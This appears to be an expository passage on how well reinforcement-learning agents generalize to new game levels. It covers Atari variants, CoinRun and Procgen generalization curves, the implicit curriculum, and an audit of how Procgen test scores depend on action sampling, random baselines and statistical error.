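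In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. The agent kept a good part of its score when only the vehicle speeds changed, but in thicker traffic its chicken hardly ever reached the other side. In Space Invaders and Hero, agents trained on the default version scored far below those trained on the variant itself. The gap was smaller in Breakout with invisible bricks, probably because a player can keep the ball in play without seeing them. Further training on the default version could also lower an agent's score on a Freeway variant.

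Freeway also shows why random play can be too low a baseline. A random player's steps forward and back largely cancel out, so it almost never gets across, whereas a player who just holds the joystick forward crosses whenever the traffic allows it. An agent can therefore score far above random play without having learnt to respond to the cars, so it is useful that Farebrother and colleagues also report the score from repeating the best single action throughout the game.

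These results show that the agents had specialized in the default version, but they don't show the kind of memorization studied in the maze experiments. Each agent trained on a single version, and the test versions follow different rules, so the lower scores may come from distribution shift alone.

### Dropout and L2 regularization

Farebrother and colleagues then tried two techniques that are routine in supervised learning. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so the network can't rely too much on any one of them. *L2 regularization* penalizes large weights. If $L(w)$ is the error that training normally minimizes for a network with weights $w_i$, the algorithm minimizes

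$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

instead, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight now has to reduce the error by enough to justify its size, which discourages elaborate solutions that fit the training data only slightly better.

The combination improved zero-shot scores on some variants, most clearly in Freeway, but not in every game. It also gave agents a better starting point for further learning on a new variant, but they lost some of their score in the default version. Such methods were rare in reinforcement learning, as Cobbe and colleagues remark in the CoinRun paper, presumably because people who tested only on the training environment saw this loss and none of the benefit. The lower training scores also account for part of any reduction in the gap between training and test scores.

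### How different are the variants?

Results from four games and a handful of variants could depend on which ones were chosen. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) therefore used every variant of three of the four games, 72 in all. The original designers had made these variants by combining a few separate changes. Space Invaders has five changes, each on or off, which gives $2^5 = 32$ versions. The changes are a wider cannon that is easier to hit, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs and invisible invaders. Breakout has 24 versions and Freeway has 16.

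This regular structure let Rusu and colleagues estimate how much each change contributes to an agent's score. Agents trained on the default version transferred to others without further learning, but very unevenly. Much of the unevenness came from *interactions*, where the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, zigzagging bombs might lower a hypothetical agent's score by 10 points and invisible invaders by 20, but both together by 60. An agent's average score over a few chosen variants therefore depends on which combinations of changes they include. Further learning for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the original training, helped in most cases.

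*Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a more sceptical view of the variants. It describes a change of mode as a slight alteration, for example in the colour or shape of objects, and testing on a new mode as not significantly different from testing on the original game. The evidence for this is fairly indirect, because the agents kept learning in the new mode before the test, and the argument rests on the same type of pre-training performing best in both cases. Changes such as invisible invaders or a ball that passes through the bricks are more than cosmetic. Still, the disagreement is hard to settle for Atari modes in general, because "mode" covers both cosmetic and more substantial changes.

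### Why the next benchmark used a generator

The great advantage of existing games is that the experimenters didn't design them. The designers of Green Hill Zone and the variants of Freeway could not have favoured one learning algorithm over another, even unconsciously. Researchers who modify games have to show that their changes are fair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on deliberately simplified Atari games, includes a study with human players to check that the changes make the games easier. In one modified version of Asterix, people's mean score rose from 1,358 to 20,384. But the score for random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063, so more generous scoring accounts for much of the increase.

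The disadvantage is that an existing game has a limited number of levels. Sonic has 47 training levels, so researchers can't use it to find out whether an agent would generalize after training on 500 or 5,000. Training on 10, 20 and 40 levels would show part of the trend, but the results would depend on which levels were in each set. The levels also differ in ways that nobody has measured. PPO's prior training included two acts of Star Light Zone, on which it did well, yet this training lowered its score on the held-out third act from 2,134 to 1,445. The third act may need different skills, or habits learned on the other two may interfere, but there is no way to tell which from only one such act.

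More hand-made levels would have helped, but OpenAI had already needed new ones for the contest, and it described the five on the leaderboard as low in quality. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) says that agents in the contest kept failing to generalize from the limited training data. Hesse, Klimov and Schulman, three of the five people behind the Sonic benchmark, also helped create CoinRun. The CoinRun paper names the Sonic benchmark as its most direct inspiration, but it replaces the fixed set of levels with a generator, which lets experimenters choose the number of training levels. It also drops the million steps of learning at test time. CoinRun is a much simpler game than Sonic, without the levers, swings and detours.

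## How performance on new levels grows with the number of training levels

Cobbe and colleagues used a level generator to train the same kind of agent on 100 CoinRun levels, then on 500, and so on, and tested each agent on new levels. Plotting the return on new levels against the number of training levels gives a *generalization curve*, which shows how many different levels an agent has to practise on before it can handle others from the same generator.

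### Nine training sets in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents in each round of the experiment. Eight each had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 training levels and played a random level from it in every episode. The ninth had an unlimited supply of levels, with a new seed for every episode. All nine trained with PPO for 256 million time steps. The experiment had five rounds with new training sets each time, so the variation between runs reflects the choice of levels as well as the run seed.

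Cobbe and colleagues write in their announcement that an episode lasts about 100 steps on average and that the agent with unlimited levels played roughly 2 million episodes. They also write that the other agents saw each level thousands to millions of times, which can't be right for most of those agents. Two million episodes come to about 20,000 per level in a set of 100 levels, but only 125 per level in a set of 16,000.

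CoinRun's test levels were harder on average than its training levels. The three difficulties are equally common in training, but Cobbe and colleagues tested only on the highest because it separates good agents from mediocre ones more clearly. Their released code does the same.

They compared two networks that Song and colleagues later reused, the three-layer NatureCNN (Nature for short) and the deeper, standard-size IMPALA. They tried the larger IMPALA-LARGE only with 500 levels and with unlimited levels. The table shows the percentage of levels in which the agents got the coin.

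| Training levels | Nature, training | Nature, held-out | Gap | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
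| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 2.70 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | -0.18 |

With 100 training levels, both networks fail on a third of the new levels but almost never on the training levels. Each increase in the number of training levels improves the held-out score, but the gains shrink. IMPALA gains almost 14 points between 100 and 500 levels and less than 2 points between 4,000 and 16,000.

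The two networks reach a small gap in different ways. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, Nature's gap shrank by 31 points, and 10 of those came from a drop in its training score. IMPALA's training score barely moved. At 16,000 levels, Nature's gap is only 1.66 points, but it still misses the coin in about one new level in eight. Even with an unlimited supply of training levels, where it has no fixed set to overfit to, Nature gets only about 90%, so more levels would not have fixed its remaining failures. IMPALA does about as well on new levels after training on just 2,000, despite a gap of almost 7 points.

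Part of the gap could come from a small distribution shift, since the test levels are harder. The effect seems minor for a well-trained agent, because the agents trained on unlimited levels (bottom row) did almost equally well in both columns. An agent that plays badly probably loses more on hard levels than on easy ones, so the gaps in the upper rows may be somewhat larger than they would be with test levels of all three difficulties.

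Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. This somewhat understates the overfitting for Nature, whose train-test gap is still almost 12 points at 4,000 levels. For IMPALA, the gap at 16,000 levels is smaller than the variation between runs.

A full curve takes 45 training runs per network, which is too many for routine comparisons. To test other changes to the agent, Cobbe and colleagues used a single set of 500 levels, on which agents still overfit substantially, and encouraged others to use the same set. They decided against comparing how fast agents learn on unlimited levels, because better-tuned settings can speed up learning without improving generalization. With a shared set, researchers may gradually tune their methods to those particular levels. This is easy to check, because the released code can also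 draw a different set of 500.

### Mazes that need many more levels

Another game may need far more training levels than CoinRun. In RandomMazes, which Cobbe and colleagues built for comparison, each level is a square maze with sides of 3 to 25 cells. The agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it and has 500 steps to find the goal. To help the agent remember where it has been, they added an LSTM, a component that carries information from one time step to the next, to the IMPALA network. They again trained for 256 million steps and tested only on difficult levels.

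With 1,000 training mazes, the agents solved 92.1% of the training levels and 68.1% of the new ones. With 16,000, they solved 99.2% and 87.5%, a gap of 11.7 points, compared with 0.27 points for IMPALA in CoinRun. The gap fell below one point only at 64,000 mazes.

These mazes contain only walls, empty cells, the goal and the agent, so visual variety can't explain why agents need so many training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest memory is the reason, and ask whether a design other than an LSTM would generalize better. The LSTM can learn the task, since agents trained on unlimited mazes solved over 99% of new ones. But it seems to lack a tendency to learn a general way of searching from few mazes.

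In RandomMazes, success on new mazes rose from 77.8% to 83.3% when the number of training mazes increased from 4,000 to 8,000. The gap between success on training and new mazes didn't reflect this improvement, staying at about 15 points because success on the training mazes rose by the same amount.

### From one game to sixteen

Three related games give little basis for general conclusions. OpenAI released Procgen in December 2019 to provide more variety. Its 16 games include platform games, mazes and shooting games. In Heist, the player searches a maze for keys that open locks of the same colour, and the last lock blocks the way to a gem. In BigFish, a small fish grows by eating smaller fish and dies if it touches a larger one. In Leaper, the player crosses busy roads and then hops across a river on logs.

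All the games produce images in the same format as CoinRun's and accept the same 15 actions, though some actions do nothing in some games, so researchers can use one network design and one set of training settings for all of them. The effect of a new seed differs a good deal between games, so 500 levels of Heist and 500 levels of BigFish don't contain the same amount of variety. In Heist, a new seed produces a new maze with the locks and keys in new places, while in BigFish it mainly affects when and where the other fish appear.

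Each game has an easy and a hard setting, which change the mixture of levels the generator produces. Individual levels still vary widely in difficulty under both. For tests of generalization, Cobbe and colleagues recommend the following:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| Computing time per game | about 3 GPU-hours | about 24 GPU-hours |

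The agents then play levels from the full distribution without further learning. This protocol is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the easy setting, with seeds 0 to 199 for training and seeds from 200 upwards for testing, which removes the tiny overlap between training and test levels. A Procgen competition adopted the limit of 200 training levels for its second round, according to an organiser in the competition's forum thread *Selecting seeds during training*. In the warm-up and first rounds, entrants could train on all levels, and the organisers did not test generalization.

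Scores in different games have different scales, so averaging them directly would give the most weight to the games with the most points. Cobbe and colleagues convert the mean return *R* in each game to a *normalized return*:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R_{\min}$ is the return of an agent trained with its images blanked out. It differs from the return of a random agent because a blind agent can still learn which actions tend to earn reward. $R_{\max}$ is the highest achievable return where this is easy to work out. For StarPilot, a shooting game, and FruitBot, in which a robot collects fruit, Cobbe and colleagues instead used the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps with larger batches, which they considered close to optimal.

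In Procgen's version of CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and $R_{\min}$ is 5, so a blind agent gets the coin in about half of the levels. An agent that gets it in 80% of levels has a mean return of 8 and a normalized return of (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. The formula also rescales the generalization gap, so a gap of 2 points becomes 0.4 in CoinRun but 0.05 in BigFish under the hard setting, where the scale runs from 0 to 40.

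Scores on Procgen's version of CoinRun aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table. In the 2018 experiments, two small squares in the corner of the image showed the character's horizontal and vertical speed, which a single image otherwise doesn't reveal. Procgen leaves out these squares, which Cobbe and colleagues say makes the game significantly harder. The test levels also differ, because Procgen's protocol doesn't restrict them to the most difficult ones.

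### From 100 to 100,000 levels

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in all 16 Procgen games. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with four seeds per set. In almost every game, agents overfit strongly to the small sets. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. According to the Procgen announcement, agents need 500 to 1,000 training levels in every game before they generalize to new levels at all.

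The standard test in the hard setting uses 500 training levels because agents begin to generalize near that number, so an improvement in their ability to generalize should be visible there. Using a single training-set size also limits compute. At 24 GPU-hours per run, each size takes 1,536 GPU-hours across 16 games and four seeds, or 64 days on one GPU.

A good result with 500 levels therefore shows that an agent can learn well from limited variety. It is weak evidence of the best the agent could do with plenty of levels, and the ranking of two methods could well reverse as the number of levels grows.

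### Why training scores can rise as levels are added

In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels improved training scores. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually makes the training examples harder to fit, because the same network has to accommodate more of them. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen training scores improve with more levels in CoinRun-Platforms, a variant of CoinRun with larger levels and several coins spread across the platforms. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them adds 9 more. The agents, again with an LSTM, trained for 2 billion steps, and the table shows their mean returns over three runs.

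| Training levels | Training return | Held-out return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 |

The training return falls as the number of training levels grows to 1,600, as it would in supervised learning, and then rises. Agents trained on unlimited levels reach a higher training return than agents trained on only 100. The gap between the return on training levels and the return on new levels has almost disappeared by 25,600 levels, but the return on new levels rises by another 30% as more levels are added.

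Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an *implicit curriculum*. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered from easy to hard. The levels in CoinRun-Platforms are not deliberately ordered, but some happen to be much easier than others, and an agent can succeed in those first. This matters more in a game than in image classification, where the program can learn from the label on every photograph, even if it can't yet recognise anything in it. An agent that always dies at the first monster never reaches the coins behind it, so it gets no reward to learn from. If it learns to jump over monsters in an easy level, it can get further in a hard one.

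Easy levels can't be the whole explanation, because a random set of 100 levels contains about the same proportion of them as a set of 100,000. The agent must be learning something different from them in the larger set. With 100 levels, it can master the easy ones by memorizing where to jump in each, which doesn't help in the hard ones. When there are too many to memorize, it has to learn something that works in many levels. In Cobbe and colleagues' account, a larger set helps if the agent generalizes even between its own training levels.

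An extreme case fits the exploration part of this account. Cobbe and colleagues picked one very difficult level in each of eight Procgen games and trained an agent on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the mean return was 0 in all eight games. Random actions almost never lead to a reward in these levels, so the agent had almost no reward to learn from. PPO makes good progress in the same games when it trains on many levels. However, the researchers chose these levels for their difficulty, and the comparison does little to explain why 100,000 levels should be better than 10,000.

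Tan, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, looked for the curriculum during training. They rewrote Procgen so that researchers can see and set over 100 of the values that a seed normally determines, such as maze size or the number of enemies. They trained PPO agents on nine games in the easy setting, drawing levels at random from an unlimited supply, and recorded progress separately for each type of level.

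The agents learned the easy types of level first. In Ninja, a platform game, they soon scored well in short levels with narrow gaps, but mastered the longest levels with the widest gaps only late in training. Tan and colleagues also tracked the *loss*, the error that PPO's updates try to reduce. The loss was largest on average in levels that were moderately difficult for the agent at the time, and this peak moved to harder levels as the agent improved. The agent could predict the outcome of levels it always won or always lost, so it had little to correct in them.

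Most of the agent's time, however, went into hard levels, although each type was equally likely to come up at the start of an episode. To measure the mismatch, Tan and colleagues defined a *loss production efficiency*. If $p_i^c$ is the share of time steps the agent spends in levels of type *c* during update *i*, and $l_i^c$ is the average loss per step there, the efficiency is

$$E_i = \frac{\sum_c p_i^c\, l_i^c}{\max_c l_i^c}$$

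Suppose an agent spends 20% of its steps in easy levels with a loss of 1.0 per step and 80% in hard levels with a loss of 0.2. The efficiency is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36% of the loss it would have if it spent every step in easy levels. This is only a rough measure of learning, since randomness in a game also causes prediction errors that practice can't remove.

Loss production efficiency seems related to how much an agent gains from a better choice of levels. Prioritized Level Replay, a method for choosing training levels, more often replays those from which the agent still seems to have much to learn, for example because it predicts its returns badly there. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that this improved both learning speed and test returns in Procgen compared with choosing levels uniformly. Tan and colleagues found that the improvement tended to be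 larger in games with low loss production efficiency, but they call the correlation only potential because there were so few games.

Tan and colleagues also removed types of level from training to test more directly whether the agent needs them as steps towards harder ones. In CoinRun, removing one group of levels stopped the agent from progressing, while removing another improved its average score, even though the test still included the missing levels. They suggest that the second group was so hard that it mostly wasted training time. Adding intermediate levels can also help. Leaper's easy setting always has equal numbers of road and water lanes, from zero to three of each. Adding six other combinations helped the agent move on to the hardest levels faster, and allowing all 16 combinations also helped, but less.

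Later work has used the same access to Procgen's settings to build a curriculum deliberately. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts 300 Leaper levels into 81 groups along four scales of difficulty, starts the agent in the easiest group, and later moves it to a group one step harder on one scale.

These experiments make it likely that agents progress from easy to hard levels and that the mixture of levels matters, but they don't explain the rise in the table above. Tan and colleagues used an unlimited supply of levels in all their main experiments, so the results don't show whether the progression is weaker with 1,000 levels than with 100,000. Tan and colleagues leave the link between the implicit curriculum and the number of level types to future work.

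### Levels that always come in the same order

The agents in the curves so far played their training levels in random order. Most Atari games instead present the same stages in a fixed order, and a player must complete one stage to reach the next. To test how this affects learning, Cobbe and colleagues trained Procgen agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began on the first level, and the agent advanced each time it completed a level until a failure ended the episode. They used the easy difficulty setting to make the task more manageable.

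In most games, the agents learned to complete the first several levels, which raised their training scores, but they rarely got past the 20th level in any game. When Cobbe and colleagues tested the agents on random sequences of levels, the agents' scores collapsed. They concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general and that their progress was an illusion.

An agent that rarely gets past level 20 effectively trains on only about 20 levels, and it plays the first in every episode but rarely reaches the twentieth. Agents generalize badly even from 100 levels, so the small number of levels alone could explain most of the result. The fixed order matters because it keeps that number small, however long training lasts.

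The drop in score also exaggerates the loss of skill on each level, because an episode continues until the agent fails. An agent that completes each level with probability *p* completes *p*/(1 − *p*) levels on average, which is 19 levels at 95%, 4 at 80% and 1 at 50%. An agent that completed 95% of its training levels and 80% of new ones would therefore lose almost four fifths of its score. The experiment shows that a rising score on a fixed sequence is poor evidence of general skill, but we would need success rates on single levels to judge how much general skill the agents had learnt.

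### What the curves depend on

A generalization curve shows how well one algorithm, with one network and a given amount of training, does on levels from one generator. A figure such as 10,000 levels therefore depends on all of these choices as well as on the game. In CoinRun, changing the network alone brought the gap below 2 points with 4,000 levels instead of 16,000. Additional seeds also can't test anything the generator never varies, such as the position of CoinRun's coin. When Cobbe and colleagues announced CoinRun, they left open how a game's complexity relates to the number of levels an agent needs, and the contrast with the visually simpler RandomMazes suggests that the answer won't be straightforward.

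The length of training affects scores on new levels, both when training levels are few and when they are unlimited. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels for 512 million steps, the agents began to overfit at around 200 million, and stopping early would have slightly improved their scores on new levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, an agent with unlimited levels kept improving well past 2 billion steps, and its mean return rose from 16 at that point to 20 at about 6 billion.

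Whether a gap appears at all can depend on the training setup. In StarPilot, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) found a gap of -0.23 points (indistinguishable from zero) after 8 million steps and 2.11 points after 25 million. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so they made fewer but larger policy updates (about 381 instead of 1,953). The comparison therefore can't show whether the gap came from the additional steps or the larger updates.

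## Audits of how the gap is measured

The StarPilot comparison comes from *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, an audit of Procgen testing that the independent researcher Abhisek Keshari released as a preprint in September 2026. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, in the easy setting, and tested them on 100 held-out levels. Most agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual 25 million. Each game had six runs, three with the standard IMPALA network and three with FPN, a variant that combines image features at several scales. Keshari also measured each game's random floor, the score from picking actions at random on the same levels.

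### Two ways to choose an action

A PPO policy assigns a probability to each of Procgen's 15 actions. With the same network, the agent can either *sample*, drawing an action at random according to those probabilities as it does during training, or be *greedy* and always take the most probable action. If the policy gives 40% to a jump and 35% to a step to the right, the sampling agent jumps in 40% of such situations and the greedy agent jumps every time.

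The table shows mean returns on held-out levels after 8 million steps.

| Game | Random floor | Sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | -2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

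In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, the agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions. When they were greedy, always taking the most probable action, they scored about half as much as random play. This pattern held in all six runs, so someone who tested only greedy play would conclude that the agents were worse than chance. In FruitBot, greedy play scored higher than sampling in all six runs, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

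A greedy agent can do worse than random play if it gets stuck. Suppose it faces a wall and its most probable action is to walk into it. The image doesn't change, so the agent picks the same action until time runs out, whereas a sampling agent soon tries something else. Some randomness can therefore help on an unfamiliar level. One of the teams in the 2020 Procgen competition ran into this problem, according to Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*. Its greedy agents stayed in one place, but the team thought that ordinary sampling made agents die too early. It settled on a compromise with a *temperature* $T$ below 1:

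$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/T}}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary sampling, and as $T$ approaches 0 it becomes greedy. At $T = 0.5$, an action that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. The team reported better scores in every game.

Keshari considered another explanation for the poor greedy scores. Several of the 15 actions often have the same effect, and in Miner three of them move the agent left. If a policy assigns 20% probability to each of those three and 25% to moving up, the greedy agent moves up, even though the total probability of moving left is 60%. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable move, but the greedy agents still scored below the floor in Miner and Heist. This makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

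The rule for choosing actions should matter little when a policy nearly always favours one action. *Entropy*, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Its maximum for 15 actions is about 2.71. An agent can have high entropy even when training has worked. The Miner agents had an entropy of 2.09, yet they played far above the floor when they sampled their actions. Depending on the game, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions that do the same thing.

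### Heist and the random floor

Keshari trained 12 Heist agents for 25 million steps. Agents in Heist get 10 points for reaching the gem and nothing otherwise, so an agent with a mean return of 3 reached it in 30% of its episodes.

| Player | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents, sampling | 6.94 | 3.00 |
| Trained agents, greedy | 3.55 | 0.92 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 |

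On the training levels, the sampling agents got the gem about twice as often as random play. On the held-out levels, they got it in 30% of episodes, against 32% for random play, so their skill did not measurably transfer. The 95% confidence interval for their difference from random play on held-out levels runs from -0.73 to +0.44 points, which still allows for a small benefit of up to about four more gems per hundred episodes.

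You can't tell this from the gap of 3.94 points alone. In FruitBot, the gap after 25 million steps was even larger, at 5.92 points, yet the held-out return was almost 24 points above the floor. Procgen's normalized return would have made the problem visible in Heist, because its zero point is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen (3.5 in the easy setting), and the held-out agents fall just below zero on that scale.

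Keshari measured the floor, the score from random play, on the same training and held-out levels used to score the agents, rather than using a published constant. Random play scored 0.39 points more on the training levels than on the held-out ones, so up to a tenth of the Heist gap may come from slightly easier training levels. However, the 0.39-point difference is within the range of chance.

More training did not help with new levels. The sampled return on training levels rose from 4.42 in the 8-million-step runs to 6.94 in the 25-million-step runs, which also used more parallel copies of the game, but on held-out levels it rose only from 2.88 to 3.00. Keshari points out that Cobbe and colleagues' test curve for easy Heist ends near 2, so the failure doesn't seem peculiar to this setup.

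But as in Freeway, random play is a weak baseline. In easy CoinRun, an agent trained without images scores about 5 and random play scores 3.28, so the agent without images would achieve about 70% of the improvement over random play that Keshari's sampling agents showed after 8 million steps. In Dodgeball, Keshari's agents beat random play but scored below the 1.5 of the agent trained without images.

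The agents were also fairly weak, with a normalized held-out return that averaged 0.19 over the eight games after 8 million steps. Keshari used a single algorithm and few runs, and finalized the plan for the statistical tests after seeing a first set of results. The contrast in Miner is too large for these problems to explain, but six runs were too few to tell whether the BigFish and BossFight agents had beaten random play. Stronger agents may depend less on the action rule, although in Heist the two rules still gave very different scores after 25 million steps.

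### What released code does at test time

Keshari read the code that twelve Procgen projects released between 2019 and 2025 to find out which action rule researchers use. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. The twelfth, for a PPO variant called Phasic Policy Gradient, trains on the full distribution of levels and has no held-out test.

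In nine of the eleven projects, the line of code that runs the test doesn't specify whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. Three of these rely on a default setting that nothing overrides, and six use the same sampling step as in training. The other two projects set the rule deliberately. Sampling is defensible because it tests the policy that PPO trained, and all eleven projects treat training and held-out levels alike. But a reader who assumes that the agent takes its most likely action at every step would misunderstand the scores, and somebody who reimplements the test that way could get very different ones.

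Six projects, including Procgen's original code, report a running average of the return on held-out episodes played while training continues. The agent doesn't learn from these episodes, so test levels don't leak into training. But the policy changes during the averaging period, so the average combines results from different policies. Suppose that over this period the return on training levels rises steadily from 7 to 8, while the held-out return stays at 5. The running averages give a gap of 2.5, although the final policy has a gap of 3.

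Keshari did not measure how much the running averages in these projects differ from tests of the final policy, and does not claim that any published number is wrong. The audit covers released code, which may differ from the scripts that produced a paper's results.

### How many levels and how many runs

Even a careful test uses a limited number of levels. If an agent succeeds on a fraction $p$ of all levels and plays $n$ independently drawn ones, the standard error of its measured success rate is

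$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agent with a 50% success rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points on 100 levels and 0.5 points on 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the agent could easily score 42% or 58% on 100 levels. If two equally good agents each play a separate set of 100 levels, a 10-point difference between their scores is not unusual.

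Replaying the same levels reduces the error only to a point. If an agent always completes half of the levels and always fails the other half, repeat attempts add no information, and the error remains 5 points however many episodes it plays. Keshari's 384 test episodes per agent used only 100 held-out levels, and the standard errors treat the episodes as independent. The results are therefore less certain as estimates for the whole generator than as scores on those 100 levels. Comparing agents with random play on the same levels removes some of this error, because an unusually easy set raises both scores.

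Keshari ran the test three times on the same trained networks, each time with a different random draw of 128 episodes. One comparison was between IMPALA and FPN on held-out Heist levels after 25 million steps, where both designs scored close to random play. The *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the three draws. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05, so whether FPN was "significantly better" depended on which levels were drawn.

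The choice of run seed adds another error. Suppose $N$ training runs of one method each play the same $L$ held-out levels once. In a simple model, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{level}}^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{NL}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ measures how much runs differ in skill, $\sigma_{\text{level}}$ how much levels differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_{\text{rest}}$ everything else. Take hypothetical values of 6, 35 and 35 percentage points. Three runs on 100 levels then have a standard error of 5.3 points. Increasing the number of levels to 10,000 reduces it to 3.5 points, and almost all of what remains comes from having only three runs. Extra test levels cost minutes of computing time, but each extra run means training another agent.

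In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how much results based on only a few runs can vary. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps per game. Most published results in this setting came from three or five runs, so they repeatedly drew small subsets of their 100 runs to see what a paper with so few might have reported. The median score across games varied so much between subsets that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs. Their data also suggest that the published order of two algorithms may be wrong.

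They also examined published Procgen results with ten runs per game. For a method *X* that its creators had claimed was better than *Y*, they estimated how often a random run of *X* would beat a random run of *Y*, averaged over the $M = 16$ games:

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(X_m > Y_m)$$

For several claimed improvements, this probability was only 50% to 70%. For UCB-DrAC, a method that trains agents on altered versions of the game images, it was 40% to 50% against Prioritized Level Replay. An improvement can be real at 60%, because a method with a slightly higher average in every game would win only somewhat more than half the time if its runs varied a lot. A value below 50% is harder to reconcile with a claim of improvement.

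A confidence interval around the mean does not show how much single runs differ, because it shrinks as researchers add runs while the differences between runs stay the same. Those differences may matter more than a precise average to someone who can train only one agent. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside the usual summary of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs. Their scores come from training, without held-out levels, so they concern only the variation between runs.

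### Researchers can overfit too

Held-out levels can show that an agent has memorized its training levels, but they offer less protection against researchers repeatedly adjusting a method until it scores well on a public benchmark. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) distinguished these two problems years before Procgen. In its terms, *data overfitting* occurs when the learned policy suits only the data it came from, and *environment overfitting* occurs when the learning algorithm suits only the environments its designer used for testing. In an extreme case, a designer could build the best policy for a well-known test problem into the algorithm, which would then beat every method that has to learn.

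Whiteson and colleagues thought data overfitting was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can supply unlimited new data. That is true only if the agent gets new data, which an agent with 200 fixed training levels does not. Their warning about designers has held up better. Designers can run the simulator as often as they like while choosing settings, so there may be little left for the algorithm to discover by the time of the official test.

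A public generator solves part of this problem. If a researcher tests 20 versions of a method, each on its own random set of 100 levels, and all have a true success rate of 50%, the best will score about 59% on average, purely by luck. Retesting that version on new seeds removes this advantage, and new seeds take almost no effort to generate. But a network size or discount factor that happens to suit Procgen's 16 games will also suit new levels of those games, so detecting that kind of overfitting requires testing on different games.

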